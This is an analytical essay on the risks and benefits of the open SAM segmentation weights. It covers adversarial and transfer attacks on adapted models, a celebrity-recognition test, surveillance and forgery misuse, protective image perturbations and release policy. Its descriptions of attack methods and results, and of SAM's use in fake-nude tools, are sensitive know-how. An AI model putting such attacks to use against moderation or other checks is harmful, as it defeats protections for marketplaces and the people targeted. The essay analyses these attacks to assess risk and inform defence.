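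More than 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February. Inside Privacy notes that it reviews the evidence without making specific policy recommendations. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, the report finds that open weights make misuse harder to prevent and trace. This is also true of SAM, but a developer can't infer from it how much harm would follow an open release, or how much of that harm would happen without one.

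### How much the public weights add to attacks on adapted models

The threat that could most clearly harm someone is that a seller alters a photograph so that a marketplace's adapted SAM misses a banned item. Even without SAM's weights, the seller could cover part of the item, send the site many test images, or compute an attack on another public model. The site already has upload limits, other checks and human reviewers to defend against these attacks.

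To find the marginal risk, suppose Meta had offered SAM only through an interface, where users send an image and a prompt and get back a mask. Attackers could no longer compute SAM's gradient directly. Jankowski and colleagues provide some evidence on how much difference this makes, because they attacked the first SAM both with and without its weights. The table shows how far the masks after each attack still overlapped the original ones, for 100 images of people and the prompt "person":

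| Attack | What it needs | IoU with the original mask (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Modified gradient-sign method | SAM's weights | 1.4 |
| SIMBA | Many queries to SAM | 67.0 |
| EBAD | Other segmentation models | 96.0 |

The two attacks that did not use SAM's weights did much worse, even though they changed the images far more. But they are only two methods, and EBAD used models much smaller than SAM. A determined attacker could collect masks from the interface and train a closer imitation of SAM, though it might still be a poor surrogate. MobileSAM, which has its own small encoder, was fairly resistant to attacks computed on SAM, but that test measured transfer from SAM to the smaller model, not the reverse.

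An interface that returned only masks would also prevent developers from training a new decoder on SAM's features. Returning the features would allow this, but developers would have to send Meta every image, and an attacker could buy the same access. Meta could watch for long runs of nearly identical images and block the account, but it couldn't see someone using another model to prepare an attack.

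Developers might also have avoided the interface and adapted something else. The added risk is very different in each case:

| Without public SAM weights, developers would have… | Added risk from releasing SAM |
|---|---|
| Adapted another public encoder, such as DINOv2 | Probably small, since attackers could download that encoder too |
| Used SAM through an interface | Probably large for services that accept strangers' images |
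| Trained their own model from scratch | Larger still, but few could afford this |
| Built nothing | All of the risk, along with all of the benefit |

Pulfer and colleagues' attacks on DINOv2 and two other encoders also worked on versions adapted with LoRA, which makes the first row plausible. The weakness comes from building on any public encoder, so closing SAM alone might only have moved it to models built on other encoders.

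New defences, such as adding a second model not adapted from SAM, could reduce the added risk. The main uncertainty is how often people try these attacks on real products. If they almost never try, the public weights have made attacks much easier but have not yet added much harm.

### Can SAM recognize people?

The other kind of harm comes from using SAM as intended, but for a bad purpose. One fear is that it could help pick out a particular person in a crowd. Jankowski and colleagues tested this with photographs of 16 celebrities, half of them women. They arranged nine faces in a grid, gave the system a person's name, and recorded which faces it outlined.

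If the system chose faces at random, about 11% of its choices would be correct, because one face in nine belongs to the named person. Its actual precision, the share of its choices that were correct, varied widely:

| Name given | Precision | Share of the person's pictures found |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Burrell | 34.3% | 80.6% |
| Prince William | 32.5% | 68.0% |
| Britney Spears | 23.2% | 96.6% |
| Michael Jackson | 11.1% | 100% |
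| Keanu Reeves | 4.0% | 8.7% |

For Michael Jackson, the system seems to have outlined every face. Precision averaged about 20% over all 16 names. This is better than chance, but the system could have achieved it without recognizing anyone. A grid contains, on average, 4.7 people of the same sex as the person named, so a system that only distinguished men from women would be right about 21% of the time.

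The best results are higher than that, so the system may have learned something about a few famous people or used other clues such as age. Even in those results, about two out of three choices were wrong.

The test is also weak evidence about SAM itself. The first SAM's public code doesn't accept text, so Jankowski and colleagues used LangSAM, which adds a separate detector, GroundingDINO. The detector matched the name to a face and drew a box around it, and SAM outlined what was inside the box. Jankowski and colleagues acknowledge that the detector could be the main source of any bias. SAM 3 accepts phrases directly, so researchers could now repeat the test on a single model.

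### Surveillance and targeting

SAM can be useful for surveillance without identifying anyone. Given a phrase such as "red backpack", SAM 3 can find every red backpack in a video and follow each one. Someone could combine it with face recognition to identify the people carrying them. Seger and colleagues warn that AI makes it cheaper for governments to analyse their camera footage, and they note that surveillance technology is already spreading in both autocracies and democracies.

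SAM itself probably adds little, because an exact outline is rarely necessary. A box around a person is enough to count or follow them, and detectors that draw boxes from a text prompt are already public. The outline matters more when the user wants to measure something, such as the area of a building in a satellite image.

The same is true of military targeting. SAM could help an army find vehicles in aerial photographs, but the army would also need the images, a way to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and weapons. Many armies could train a segmentation model themselves. SAM 3's licence bans military use, but an army could ignore it.

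Neither Seger and colleagues nor Jankowski and colleagues document a case in which someone used SAM for surveillance or targeting. Such uses would be hard for outsiders to detect because users run the weights on their own computers. If Meta offered SAM only through an interface, it could record requests, but a request to outline every person in a street looks the same whether it comes from the police or a traffic engineer.

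### Documented misuse in fake sexual images

We have direct evidence of misuse for image forgery. Many tools that create fake nude images of real people first select part of a photograph and then use an image generator to redraw it. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) surveys six open-source tools for removing or changing clothing and lists two that use SAM to make the selection. This abuse mostly targets women, and the harms include extortion and harassment.

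The risk existed before SAM. Kapoor and colleagues note that people had long made such images with Photoshop, and that a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women by 2020. Open image generators then made the abuse much easier. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, to target individuals, abusers mainly use LoRA add-ons for these generators that are trained on pictures of one person.

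SAM saves the abuser the work of selecting an area by hand, which matters most to someone who produces many images. Without SAM, the abuser could use another segmentation model or draw a rough outline. Some services need no outline. In January 2026, users of the social network X asked its hosted AI system, Grok, to create sexualized images of real people, including children. Qiwei and colleagues cite audits that found that over half of the image-editing requests involving people were attempts to undress someone.

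SAM's marginal risk here is therefore much smaller than that of the image generators, though not zero. A closed version of SAM would have trouble refusing requests that serve this abuse, because a clothing shop might need exactly the same outline. Defences aimed at other parts of the process are more promising. Kapoor and colleagues consider it feasible to crack down on models made specifically for this abuse and on the websites that spread the images.

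### Altering photographs so that SAM can't cut them out

People could also use SAM's weakness to protect their pictures. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, propose a "right to be unsegmented". Owners would add a faint pattern to their photographs before publishing them, so that anyone who tried to cut out a person or a sculpture with SAM would get a useless mask.

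Their method has two stages. It first warps parts of the image to make a distorted version, x̂, whose shapes no longer match the original but whose textures still look natural. It then looks for a small change δ to the original image x that pulls its features towards those of the distorted version. With E for SAM's image encoder and d for the difference between two sets of features:

make d( E(x + δ), E(x̂) ) − d( E(x + δ), E(x) ) as small as possible

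SAM then tends to outline shapes from the distorted version, although a person still sees the original. Lu and colleagues found that pulling features towards a natural-looking target transferred better between models than just pushing them away from the original.

They computed the patterns on the smallest SAM with ε = 8 and tested them on 1,000 images:

| Model used to cut out the object | mIoU (out of 100) | Masks with an IoU below 50 |
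|---|---|---|
| Smallest SAM | 51.5 | 43.9% |
| Middle SAM | 66.1 | 26.4% |
| Largest SAM | 69.0 | 23.4% |
| FastSAM | 28.8 | 70.0% |

This protection is weak. More than half of the masks still had an IoU of at least 50 on the model Lu and colleagues used to compute the patterns, and about three-quarters did on the largest model. The comparison doesn't include unaltered images, so some of the poor masks may have other causes, especially with FastSAM. Croce and Hein's attack on the largest SAM showed that stronger patterns are possible when the model is known.

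But a forger doesn't have to use a known model. An attacker who wants to fool a marketplace only has to fool the one model it runs, whereas the owner of a photograph has to fool every model a forger might try. Suppose a pattern added to the photograph has an independent 90% chance of stopping each of four tools. A forger who tries all four then succeeds 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time. A forger can also trace the outline by hand, which no pattern can prevent.

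Future models make this worse, as *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues about tools that protect photographs from face recognition. The owner alters a picture once, and that change has to work against every model built later. Someone who has saved the picture can wait for a model that the change doesn't work against.

Forgers can also try to remove the pattern. *VETO* (2026) presents a method for protecting images from AI editing, but cropping or JPEG compression can substantially weaken the protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary image generators could strip the protection from pictures in eight case studies covering six schemes. None of the six was designed to block SAM, but patterns against SAM are also faint changes to pixel values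 and may be just as easy to remove.

Some protections fail even if nobody tries to remove them. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports tests in which this happened with Glaze, a tool meant to stop AI models from copying an artist's style. Qiwei and colleagues tested four methods for protecting images from being turned into fake nudes. Only one worked well, and only when the defender knew exactly which part of the image the abuser would select. People who rely on these tools could be less safe if they publish pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

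### A better use: showing where someone edited a picture

A pattern that stops SAM from detecting objects in an image can be more useful for detecting forgery than for preventing it. *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (Song, Luo and Wan, 2025) describes adding such a pattern to a photograph so that SAM detects no objects in it. If someone later replaces part of the picture, the new part lacks the pattern, so SAM can outline it and show where the edit is.

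Song and colleagues tested this with five AI editing methods and a budget of ε = 16. They used the F1 score to measure how well the area SAM found matched the edited area. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the system misses edited pixels or flags untouched ones. SAM scored between 0.95 and 0.97, about the same as EditGuard, an earlier method that hides information in the image. In a separate test on edited images without the protective pattern, SAM scored only 0.35.

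This use avoids the main problem with Lu and colleagues' approach, because the pattern only has to fool one model, which the owner chooses. Open weights help because anyone can check a picture with the same version of SAM years later, even if Meta has stopped supporting it.

The open weights also help a careful forger, who could edit the picture and then compute a new pattern to hide the edit from SAM. Song and colleagues' main tests cover random damage to the image but not this attack. If the forger instead removes the whole pattern, SAM will detect objects everywhere, which would show that the picture had been altered but not where.

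### What would be lost without open weights

Local use may be the greatest benefit for medicine. A hospital can run SAM on its own computers and train it on patients' scans without sending them to an outside company. Kapoor and colleagues list local use among the distinctive properties of open models, along with the freedom to customize them. With the weights, a small laboratory that studies an unusual kind of microscope image can adapt SAM without waiting for a supplier to add support, which could take a long time.

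Open weights also make research easier to repeat. Companies often retire closed models, so other scientists may be unable to reproduce a result a few years later. A saved SAM checkpoint doesn't change. But some research requires more than the weights. For example, researchers would need the training data to find out whether SAM 3 performs badly on some groups of people because of its training images, and Meta hasn't released most of that data.

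Outside scrutiny has been a clear benefit of releasing SAM's weights. Researchers needed them for the white-box attacks, the transfer attacks and the tests of robust training. If Meta had kept the weights private, the encoder would have had the same weaknesses, but outsiders would have found them more slowly, if at all.

Seger and colleagues reply that a developer can get much of this benefit by giving the weights only to selected auditors. That might work for an urgent safety test, but it would probably have produced less research on SAM. That research came from many university groups with different ideas, and a selection panel might not have chosen them. Auditors who depend on Meta for access might also hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company.

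Scrutiny makes users safer only if someone acts on it. More than three years after the first attack, Meta's later versions of SAM still fail under attack, and most proposed defences are research prototypes. For now, the research mainly helps developers who read it and test their own models.

### Dependence on one supplier and one encoder

With open weights, a company can keep using SAM even if Meta raises prices, changes its terms for later versions or loses interest. The company therefore relies less on Meta as a supplier, though it still relies just as much on the encoder that Meta trained.

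Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models can reduce the risk of many products failing in the same way, because developers customize the models and so make them more varied. But customized models can still share weaknesses. A tool for outlining tumours and a tool for mapping roads, both adapted from SAM, produce very different masks, but if both keep most of Meta's encoder, one attack method may work on both.

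A closed SAM would concentrate the risk even more, since every customer would use the same encoder on Meta's servers. One technical failure or change of policy could stop all of their products at once, though Meta could also repair the encoder for everyone in a day. With open weights, products can run on separate copies of the encoder, so no single failure stops them all, but each copy has to be repaired separately.

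Openly releasing one model can also make later, closed models easier to attack. Wang and colleagues' pattern for SAM 3 also worked on SAM 3.1, without using SAM 3.1's weights. If Meta kept a future SAM private but trained it from SAM 3's encoder, attackers could use SAM 3 as a surrogate to develop their attacks. Keeping the new model closed would therefore protect it properly only if its encoder differed enough from SAM 3's. Meta could check this by testing attacks developed on SAM 3 against the new model.

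### Where SAM differs from a language model

Several of the strongest arguments against open language models have little force for SAM:

- Fine-tuning can remove a language model's training to refuse harmful requests. SAM has no such training to remove, since it outlines whatever the user indicates.
- A language model might explain how to make a weapon. SAM returns masks, so it can't pass on dangerous instructions.
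- The operator of a closed language model can block many harmful requests by reading them. For SAM, the harm usually depends on what the user does with the mask afterwards, which the operator can't see.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes the most intensive checks for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. This makes sense if greater capability brings greater danger, as it may for a language model that can plan a cyberattack. But even the most accurate segmentation model could be useful mostly for harmless tasks, such as cutting objects out of photographs. For SAM, a better trigger for these checks would be the number of sensitive products likely to depend on its encoder.

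The argument about transfer attacks does apply to SAM, and it may be stronger there than for language models. An attack string computed on one language model has to work on another company's model, which has different weights, whereas an adapted SAM often contains the same weights that the attacker downloaded.

Some arguments for openness also differ between SAM and language models. Supporters of open language models want more people to have a say in what a model may discuss, but this hardly matters for a model that outlines objects. The practical benefits, such as local use and cheap adaptation, matter more.

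### Policy at the end of 2026

Governments have so far done little to restrict open weights. In the United States, the NTIA advised monitoring them, and the current administration is wary of AI rules in general. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that President Trump had told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to AsiaOne, the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The exemption reflects a practical limit that also applies to SAM, since export controls can do little about a file that people around the world already have.

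Companies also continue to publish large models. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, and The Rundown AI reported that Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December. Neither model is much use for attacking an adapted SAM, because the attack needs SAM's encoder or a closely related one. But such releases make it less likely that one company could prevent access to a general capability by withholding its own model.

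Since releasing its Llama 4 language models in April 2025, Meta has published the weights of SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, but with more conditions than before. These conditions burden researchers and law-abiding companies more than attackers.

### What Meta could do with the next version

*Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that open and closed release aren't the only choices. Seger and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, giving auditors early access and paying outsiders who find problems. Meta could give several independent groups the next SAM checkpoint three months before everyone else. They could test it with existing and new attacks and measure how well attacks developed on SAM 3 transfer to it.

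Meta could test the model against attacks before releasing it and publish the results beside the usual accuracy scores, so that a hospital or marketplace could see them before building on the model. This would take Meta some time and computing, but users would keep nearly all the benefits of open weights. Testing after the release would help less, because many developers would already have adapted the model.

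Testing a model before release is of little use unless a bad result can change the decision to release it. A rule against releasing any model that fails when an invisible pattern is added to an image would have blocked every version of SAM so far, along with most other vision models. It would be more workable to compare each new checkpoint with the last one. If attacks did more damage to the new checkpoint or transferred more easily to models adapted from it, Meta would delay the release and try to fix the problem before anyone else had the weights.
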